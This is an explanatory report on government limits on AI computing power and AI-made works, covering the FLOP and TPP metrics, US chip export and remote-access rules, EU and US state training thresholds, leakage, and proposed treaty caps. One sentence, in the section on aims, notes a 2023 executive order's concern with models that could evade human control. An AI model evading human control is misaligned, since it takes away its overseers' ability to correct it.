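# Government limits on AI computing power and AI-generated works: the policy tools and the evidence on their effects

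## How compute and AI output are counted, and how a limit can fail

Government limits on artificial intelligence (AI) restrict either the computing power used for AI systems or the works those systems produce. Limits on computing power began in earnest in October 2022, when the United States started requiring licences for sales of the fastest AI chips to China. The European Union followed in 2024 with duties for developers of the largest models. Limits on works are more scattered. Regulators, funding bodies and some private platforms now cap, screen or exclude books, videos and applications made with AI.

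All these rules depend on a count. To limit computing, officials must decide how to measure it for a chip or a project, and to limit AI-generated works, they must define what counts as one work.

### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" means the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. They count it in chips or in operations. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a machine does it. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the speed. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) points out that many papers write "FLOPS" for both.

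A limit in FLOP restricts the size of a project, whereas a limit in FLOP/s restricts the size of the machine that runs it. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a theoretical peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 320 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 of them would need 12 days. Chips never sustain their peak, so at 40 per cent of it the 10,000 would need about a month.

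In training, a developer builds a model by running a very large body of text or images through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A long first stage, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities, and shorter stages of fine-tuning adapt it to particular tasks. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and its total inference compute can then exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimated that most AI compute already went to running models. Even so, current compute governance targets training, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A rule on training runs does not cover inference, the larger share of computing, while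 a rule on chips affects both training and inference because the same chips can do either job.

There is no agreed method for counting the compute in a training run. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and omit trial runs and fine-tuning. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must also include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes counting every earlier computation that could have changed the model's output, back to the last point at which a human significantly changed the input. One model can thus have three different totals. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that these details are unimportant because pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year and fine-tuning adds little to it. It also mentions an exception, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training,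 and the argument holds only while such cases stay rare. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU, US and British approaches and found that all three relied on figures from the developers themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

AI companies often meter output by the token, a fragment of text about three-quarters of a word long. Regulators and funding bodies count works, such as titles, episodes or applications. The two scales are largely unrelated. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs two operations per parameter for each token it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters would then need about 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP to write a novel of 100,000 words, or 26 seconds of an H100's peak output. A single training run at the EU's threshold uses as much compute as writing nearly 400 million such novels. No plausible limit on compute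 would therefore reduce the number of AI-written books, so the bodies concerned about that number count books.

### Total processing performance

The US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula stands in the export-control entry for AI chips, which the US Commerce Department's export-control agency reprinted in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

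TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for a calculation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes the 2 because this calculation counts as two operations by industry convention, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longest number being multiplied. Most AI chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length offsets this. In the agency's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

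The H100's 16-bit speed gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its 8-bit speed gives about the same result (1,979 × 8). NVIDIA's datasheet lists the 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk because that figure assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many zeros. The export rules accept only the speed on dense data, which is half as high. A reader who missed the asterisk would calculate a TPP of nearly 32,000.

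A chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of chip) is at least 5.92. The second test covers small, dense chips that a buyer could wire together in large numbers. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and its successor, the H200, at almost ten times the limit, which is consistent with using the 1,600 threshold.

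TPP does not measure memory. The H100 and H200 contain the same processor and have the same TPP, but the H200 has more and faster memory and is better at inference. When the US government made H200 sales to China possible in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a TPP limit of 21,000 and a separate limit on how fast a chip can exchange data with its memory.

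### The instruments

Limits on compute and on AI-made works take nine main forms:

- An export licence is a government's permission to send a listed product to a particular buyer abroad.
- A country quota fixes how much computing capacity exporters may send to one country over a set period.
- An end-use control makes a licence depend on what the buyer will do with the product and for whom, wherever it is shipped.
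- A training threshold attaches duties, such as risk assessments and incident reports, to any model whose training took more than a stated number of operations.
- A building moratorium stops the construction of data centres for a time; in April 2026 the Maine House of Representatives voted 82 to 62 to advance a bill for one, as POWER magazine reported.
- A ceiling on works restricts how many items one person or company may publish or submit in a given period.
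- Compulsory review before release obliges a producer to get approval before the public can see a work.
- Exclusion from a public benefit leaves AI-made work lawful but bars it from a grant, a prize or a subsidy.
- An outright block forbids the activity or cuts off access to it.

Some of these rules set caps, which nobody may exceed without permission, and others set thresholds. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers, also included a cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let exporters send one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence. The agency withdrew most of the Diffusion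 Rule in November 2026 and, in the same document, created an end-use control with a limit of 12 million TPP for data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A threshold is a quantity above which an activity remains lawful but carries duties. For example, a developer who trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in the EU complies in full by assessing its risks and reporting its incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes a threshold as a filter that picks out the models that deserve closer scrutiny. Growth in the number of models above the limit would mean that a cap on training runs had failed, but it is not evidence that a threshold has failed.

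A labelling duty requires producers to mark AI-made works but sets neither a cap nor a threshold, so a producer who marks every AI-made video may release as many as before. Labels can still affect quantity indirectly if audiences avoid the marked works or a platform ranks them lower. They can also help in applying a cap on AI-made works, which is hard to apply unless someone can tell which works are AI-made.

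### What governments want from the limits

The longest-standing aim is to keep a rival from gaining military capability. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the vast resources China was putting into defence modernisation, including its programme for turning civilian technology to military use. The January 2026 rule also aims to protect supply at home, so exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.

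Another aim is to slow or supervise dangerous development. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, singled out models that could help non-experts make biological weapons, could power cyberattacks or could evade human control. The order required developers to report large training runs but did not forbid them. Plans to halt such runs have come mainly from researchers. Ansari describes one, the "Global Compute Pause Button", which would make chips stop working after a fixed number of operations.

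Governments usually justify moratoria on building data centres by the electricity the centres use and its effect on local grids and bills. Limits on AI-generated works have two further purposes, which are to protect the income and visibility of human creators, who compete with material that costs almost nothing to make, and to protect public budgets and review systems. A funding agency has a fixed budget and a limited number of expert readers. If an application that once took a month to produce now takes an afternoon, the agency can receive more applications than its budget and readers can handle.

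### Displacement and leakage

A perfectly enforced limit can still miss its aim if the restricted activity moves elsewhere, which is called displacement. Much displacement is legal. The term is broader than diversion, in which lawfully sold chips reach a buyer or country not allowed to have them.

Activity can move to another country, as when a company that cannot build a data centre at home builds it across the border. It can also move from buying to renting. A Chinese company barred from importing an H100 can rent time on one in a foreign data centre over a network, an arrangement known as remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the November 2026 rule is meant to close this route (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). That same month, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for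 China* that China had two routes to Nvidia computing power, renting abroad and buying chips slow enough to comply with the rules, and that both were running short.

Those slower chips and chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei are examples of displacement to substitutes. A substitute seldom replaces the original one for one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to meet the export rules. An analyst who counted chips and ignored their TPP would greatly overstate how much of the lost computing power the substitutes had replaced.

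Finally, developers can use methods that need less compute, since better algorithms steadily lower the number of operations needed for a given ability. This is the hardest way around a limit to observe, because it requires no chip shipments or new data centres. A limit may therefore appear to hold when hardware is counted, even though developers have already reached the ability it was meant to delay.

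The leakage rate measures displacement by dividing the activity that reappears elsewhere by the activity that the limit removed. If a limit removes 100 units of computing from a country and 60 units reappear abroad, the leakage rate is 60 per cent and the net reduction is 40 units. The forms of displacement can overlap. For example, a company that rents chips in Malaysia has both changed country and switched from buying to renting, but its capacity should be counted only once.

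How much a given leakage rate matters depends on the policy's aim. If a moratorium in Maine sends a data centre to Texas, leakage is 100 per cent. The moratorium has still worked if its aim was to limit the load on Maine's grid, but not if its aim was to reduce the world's electricity use. For an export control, what matters most is who the new user is. Sixty units used by an ally's companies would not harm the American aim, but renting them to a Chinese military supplier would defeat most of it.

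### The counterfactual

Both numbers in the leakage rate depend on a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the limit. If the country in the example had 300 units of computing before the limit and 250 a year later, a before-and-after comparison gives a reduction of 50. But if capacity would otherwise have reached 350, the limit removed 100. If 60 units appeared abroad, leakage is 120 per cent using the first estimate and 60 per cent using the second. If companies would have built 20 of those 60 units abroad anyway, the limit displaced only 40, and the rate using the second estimate falls to 40 per cent.

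No one can observe what would have happened without the limit, so analysts estimate it from past trends, from similar places without the limit, or from a model. IFP used a model to estimate that, with no American chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. If the government approved sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip for the Chinese market, the ratio would drop below four. The difference between those ratios is the estimated effect of blocking exports. It depends heavily on the assumption of no smuggling, which makes blocking exports look as effective as possible.

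Comparison with similar places works better for a state moratorium than for export controls on China, because a state can be compared with dozens of others, while China has no close equivalent. Other causes also act at the same time as a limit. A Chinese company may buy fewer Nvidia chips because of an American licence rule, because its own government prefers Huawei, or because Nvidia has none to spare. Buyers who expect a limit also stock up before it takes effect, which raises purchases beforehand, lowers them afterward and makes the limit's effect look larger than it was.

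## The texts of the rules on chips and rented computing

The American limits on AI chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security can amend these without a vote in Congress and, under a 2018 law, without first asking for public comment. It has changed the parts on AI chips every year since 2022. The regulations set out what a chip seller, a data centre or a chip factory may do without a licence, but they are not evidence of what those companies actually do. One large part, the AI Diffusion Rule, remained in the published regulations for 22 months, and the agency never enforced it.

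### The rules up to 2024

The October 2022 licence requirement for China covered the fastest AI chips, computers containing them and the machines that make such chips. The first version controlled a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the second test as a weak point because manufacturers could understate the exchange speed or sell chips on which the buyer could adjust it. The agency had also underestimated how far a developer could get by combining many slower chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from a Chinese factory, although the controls had set their threshold at 14 to 16 nanometres.

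In October 2023 the agency dropped the exchange-speed test, extended the licence requirement to more countries and began to consider who owned the buyer. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply these chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in a country under a US arms embargo, even if the company took delivery elsewhere. The regulations list the embargoed countries as Country Group D:5. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts their number at more than 20, including China, Iran, North Korea and Sudan. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. These provisions legally cover the whole group, although lawyers and officials mostly discuss them as rules about Chinese companies.

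In October 2024 the agency added a pre-approval scheme for foreign data centres. In December it began requiring export licences for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until January 2025, a buyer in most of the world could import an H100 chip without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) formally extended the licence requirement for the most tightly controlled chips to every country, then relaxed it by different amounts for three groups of countries. One of the agency's reasons was that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover.

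The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could continue to buy chips without individual licences if they certified, among other things, that they would not rent companies from outside the tier enough computing power to train a leading model. The Diffusion Rule therefore already limited remote access. Nothing changed for the bottom tier, which consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The agency kept its presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses a licence unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception.

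The quotas applied to the countries in between, such as India, Poland and Switzerland:

| What the limit covered | Total processing performance | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in a calendar year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, all ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One pre-approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
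| One pre-approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A country's quota could double if its government gave the United States security assurances. A pre-approved company's chips did not count towards the quota, and by 2027 one such company could have held more than six times as much computing power as all the country's ordinary licence holders together. The agency created this imbalance deliberately, so that large buyers would apply for approved status and accept its security conditions. It set the company quotas about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

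Companies from top-tier countries could get a broader approval that let them build in many countries. Under it, they could place at most 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the top tier and at most 7 per cent in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The administration did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Since no exporter had to observe the quotas, the rule provides no evidence on whether country quotas work. At most, it could have influenced companies between January and May 2025, while they still expected it to apply.

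### The H200 rule

In its rule of 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls on the H200 and less advanced chips by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The last requirement prevents manufacturers from qualifying with new chips designed to fall just under the limits.

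The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped from a third country and to Chinese companies' sites outside China and Macau. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

The exporter must meet nine conditions:

1. It reports how many units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, gives the chip's speed, memory and power figures, and explains any change to them since launch.
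2. It certifies that the exports will not delay any American order, existing or new, and will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
3. It shows that the total processing performance sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50 per cent of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product since launch.
4. It confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical-weapon or biological-weapon uses, that no party to the sale is on the relevant blacklists, and that no barred party will get remote access.
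5. It obtains and submits a description of the checks that the Chinese recipient makes on its own customers.
6. It lists every intended remote user that is located in, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
7. If the recipient rents out computing, the exporter verifies that the recipient will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the agency's permission, and will not give barred parties remote access to them.
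8. It describes the physical security of the site.
9. It has an independent laboratory test every shipment in the United States before export.

The volume ceiling in the third condition is cumulative. Nvidia may send China and Macau up to half as many H200s as it has shipped to American customers since the chip's launch, so one million shipped to American customers would allow up to 500,000 to China and Macau. Sales from before the rule count, and the H200 had already been on the American market for more than a year, so Nvidia began with a large allowance.

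The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not be controlled by a company from China or another embargoed country, and may have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may test only a sample from each batch. The testing must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China.

The laboratory confirms only the technical figures. The exporter or the Chinese customer supplies all the information about the users, and the agency's remaining safeguard is its promise to check the certifications routinely by whatever methods it finds appropriate. An exporter that meets all nine conditions is entitled to a review without the presumption of denial, but not to a licence. The agency expected about 100 additional applications a year.

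Critics objected to both the policy's aim and its enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy gives China high-end chips it could not otherwise obtain, and so helps it build better models. The agency addresses this concern with conditions on supply and volume, which are meant to keep China's computing capacity from overtaking the United States'. These conditions limit China's share of each product but set no fixed ceiling on its total.

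### China's restrictions on foreign chips

An H200 sale also needs the Chinese government's consent. China restricts purchases of foreign AI chips mainly through unpublished instructions to companies and customs officers, so the terms are known from press reports. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel their orders.

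The H200 got a similar reception. The week the American rule appeared, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let the chip in. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips for a few large companies.

### Foreign subsidiaries and the rental gap

The November 2023 requirement already covered a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, for example in Singapore. The Diffusion Rule then moved that requirement from its own section of the regulations into the new worldwide licence requirement. When the agency announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably ask whether the older requirement still applied.

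The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to answer in writing. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirms that exporters still need a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent anywhere outside the United States. The non-enforcement policy had covered only other buyers. Until further notice, the guidance adds, "bona fide operators" of data centres need not stop using, storing or servicing chips they already have. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, pointed out that the guidance does not define the term.

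These rules governed who could own a chip, so a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could still buy H100s and rent them to a Chinese customer. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009. BIS concluded in that opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it repeated that position in 2014.

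Congress had considered closing the gap with a new law. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the act would let the agency directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. In November the agency acted under its existing powers instead.

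### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on publication, on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies at once and the agency collects comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" in official use. The Bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

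Its main provision is a new section of the regulations, § 744.24. The agency made the licence requirement for shipping a chip depend on later rental, but did not declare the rental itself an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to a company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the duty by not asking. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly. The agency reviews applications case by case.

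Section 744.24 can apply to data centres anywhere abroad. It is aimed at third countries, although Johnson's news report describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries, where sales already needed a licence. The section does not apply when a Chinese company rents a chip in a data centre inside the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country is not exported. The Remote Access Security Act would extend to computing hosted in the United States, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes.

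Most of the detail in § 744.24 deals with ways in which a data centre might stay outside it:

- **Linked data centres.** An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing one facility into several. The agency adds up the computing of data centres that form a network to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **Changes of use after the sale.** A data centre may buy its chips for European customers and later switch to Chinese ones. The owner or operator then needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. The legal basis is that the regulations treat a new use or user within the same foreign country as a transfer.
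- **Foreign products.** Export rules often exempt foreign goods with only a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster explain that this exemption is not available here, so building the chips into a foreign-made server changes nothing.
- **Existing services.** Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. For an operator that needs new chips every few years, losing access to them would be a serious penalty.

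Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media user sees next, are exempt. The agency considers them a lesser threat to national security. The exemption lets a Chinese retailer or video platform rent large amounts of computing abroad. But the exemption depends on how the chips are used, and a cluster that ranks videos can also train a language model. A data centre that relies on the exemption needs to know what its customer runs, which cloud companies often cannot see in detail.

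The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the agency sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The requirement covers every customer except companies with an American parent, for which exporters can file reports instead. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system.

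A January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires factories that make chips for other companies to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip. The November rule also leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is from a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. Otherwise, a Chinese company that cannot buy or rent American chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them.

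### The 12 million limit in numbers

At about 15,800 TPP per chip, the limit equals about 758 H100s. Dividing it by 16 gives the peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, whichever chips the data centre uses:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s

At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster just under the limit delivers 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 386 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take over ten years, and its result would be long out of date by then, so the cluster is no use for training a model of that size.

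The same cluster could train a smaller model, using 10^24 FLOP, in about 39 days. Training with 8-bit numbers gives twice as many operations from the same TPP, which shortens the 10^25 FLOP run to about 193 days if utilisation stays the same. The limit is still strict compared with earlier rules. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in a middle-tier country import more than twice as much computing every year without a licence.

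The agency says the rule is meant to keep foreign data centres from supplying the computing needed to train or run advanced models, but the limit constrains running them at a single site much less than training them. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Running a model often uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at 10 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s could produce about 375,000 tokens a second. That is over 30 billion a day, enough for a sizeable commercial service.

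The limit applies to a data centre or a linked group of them, not to a customer's total. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, and none of them would cross the limit. If those 7,500 chips worked as one cluster, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days. Two provisions partly address this. If the operators connect their sites to share work, the sites count as linked and the agency adds up their computing. An operator that knows it is providing indirect access for a Chinese company through an intermediary must also count that access. But an operator generally cannot see what its customer rents elsewhere.

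How much the split would hinder the customer depends on the work. Inference is easy to divide because each site can serve different users with its own copy of the model. Separate experiments are also easy to divide. Training one large model is harder because the sites must exchange updates during training, and that exchange might itself make them count as linked. The definition covers digital links, but it was written with facilities in mind that operate as a unified whole. It is open to argument whether it also covers ten independent data centres connected only by the customer's software. Morrison Foerster name the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for industry comments, and advise operators with several sites to consider serving Chinese customers from separate facilities.

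### The case for the rule and the objections

The government argues that if shipping an H100 to a Chinese company requires a licence because of what the company could do with it, the same reasoning applies when the company uses the chip over a network. The agency calls the new control a logical extension of the existing ones, and the uses it wants to prevent include weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Outside the government, the Institute for Security and Technology describes cloud access as the easiest way around the limits on physical exports. The argument for consistency is strong, since a control on ownership that ignores rental mainly changes who owns the chips. It does not establish that 12 million TPP is the right limit, or that Chinese developers will have less computing once they have adjusted.

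Industry's objections concern cost, uncertainty and fairness. Data centres must now find out who owns their customers and watch for changes in ownership, and in the five named countries even a local company with no Chinese customers needs a licence for its chips. *AI Export Controls*, a paper on the earlier bills from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, accepts that limits on remote access would probably hinder adversaries' military development, but predicts that they would also slow innovation in the United States. Lost sales could cause this, because a foreign data centre that loses its Chinese tenants has less reason to buy American chips.

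The most specific complaint is that the rule is unfair. For over a decade the agency's published position was that renting out computing was not an export, and companies built data centres on that understanding. Morrison Foerster write that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. If the agency's reading prevails, some operators may face enforcement for arrangements they had thought lawful. They also had no chance to object before the rule took effect. Their comments are due four weeks before the 90-day deadline, and the agency does not have to answer them by then.

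## The texts of the rules on training runs and model access

Limits on chips restrict who may have computing power. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea also regulate how developers use it, by attaching duties to AI models trained with more than a stated number of operations. A developer that carries out these duties may train a model of any size.

### Four laws with a training threshold

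| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
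| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year on fines | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

Under the EU law, the regulator presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer may argue otherwise. The Commission may place a model below that number in the same class because of its abilities or reach, and it can change the threshold. It was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces.

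A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) list the AI Office's powers, which include demanding information, running its own evaluations and ordering a developer to recall a model from the market. The recall power is the closest any of the four laws comes to a ban, but a model's size alone is not enough to trigger it.

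In California, the developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on the model at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they break it. New York's law imposes similar duties on companies of that size but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. South Korea requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to send the results to the ministry. It can fine developers for ignoring an order to correct a breach.

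The penalties vary much more than the thresholds. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours at 40 per cent of peak speed, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The maximum penalty in Korea is about one seven-thousandth of that cost, and California's is less than 1 per cent of it. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

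### What counts towards the threshold

The EU guidelines have the most detailed counting rules. Developers include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities before release. They count every operation equally, whereas the American TPP formula gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. If they generate 100 samples of private training data and keep the best ten, they count the compute for all 100. They leave out the compute for safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of any larger "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one (distillation). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

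The EU rule counts the computing power used to generate training data, which is a form of inference because a finished model produces the data. Answering users' requests counts towards none of the four thresholds. *Beyond Training* also found that the EU law, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory plans do not address this use of inference. The duties do extend past training, since a developer must report an incident that happens while customers are using the model.

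This omission matters because developers can substitute inference for training. A model often answers a hard question better if it makes many attempts and picks the best one, or if it reasons for longer. *Beyond Training* suggests that a model using these methods may need only 10^24 FLOP of training to gain an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP in a model that answers in one pass. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is below all four thresholds. To count inference as well, regulators would need a reliable way to monitor it.

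### Whether developers stay below the line

No published evidence shows that a developer has kept a training run below a threshold to avoid the duties, though several writers explain how one could. *Beyond Training* lists four methods from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power for inference. Tech Policy Press warns that developers can structure their computing to stay under a limit.

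Avoidance would be hard to detect because developers supply the figures themselves. The EU guidelines accept an estimate that the developer honestly believes to be accurate within 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Developers may also stay below the threshold for commercial reasons, since smaller models are cheaper to run. A group of models just under the threshold would be some evidence of avoidance, but few companies train at this scale. The largest of them probably have little incentive to keep a model under the threshold, because they already have to meet the duties for their biggest models.

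### Proposals for true caps

A true cap would forbid the larger run. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe how governments could build a "pause button" for such runs. They set no limits of their own but cite two from other proposals, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and a maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster. A cluster at that maximum would have about 100,000 H100s and, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would reach the training ceiling in only about three days.

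The plan would build some controls into the chips, such as a tamper-proof limit on operations or a licence the chip needs to keep working. A global registry would track chips, sellers would check their customers, and governments would set production quotas. Inspectors would audit supply chains and computing logs, and authorities could seize illicit chips or fine data centres. The white paper compares this to income tax, which employers withhold in advance and inspectors check afterwards. It concedes some of the hardware is not ready and does not assume governments are willing.

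The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people, published a more exact draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, so a group small enough to be exempt could not realistically break the ban. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and its members could respond to a violation with measures up to disabling the hardware by force.

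Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a milder system in which regulators would eventually approve each of the largest training runs in advance. An international agency would certify national regulators, and countries without a certified regulator could not import advanced chips. To look for undeclared runs, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for such a run.

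Supporters of compute limits argue that a regulator can estimate a training run's size before it starts, whereas a model's dangerous abilities may appear only after training. The small number of suppliers also helps regulators. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods under international nuclear export controls has six to 59 manufacturers.

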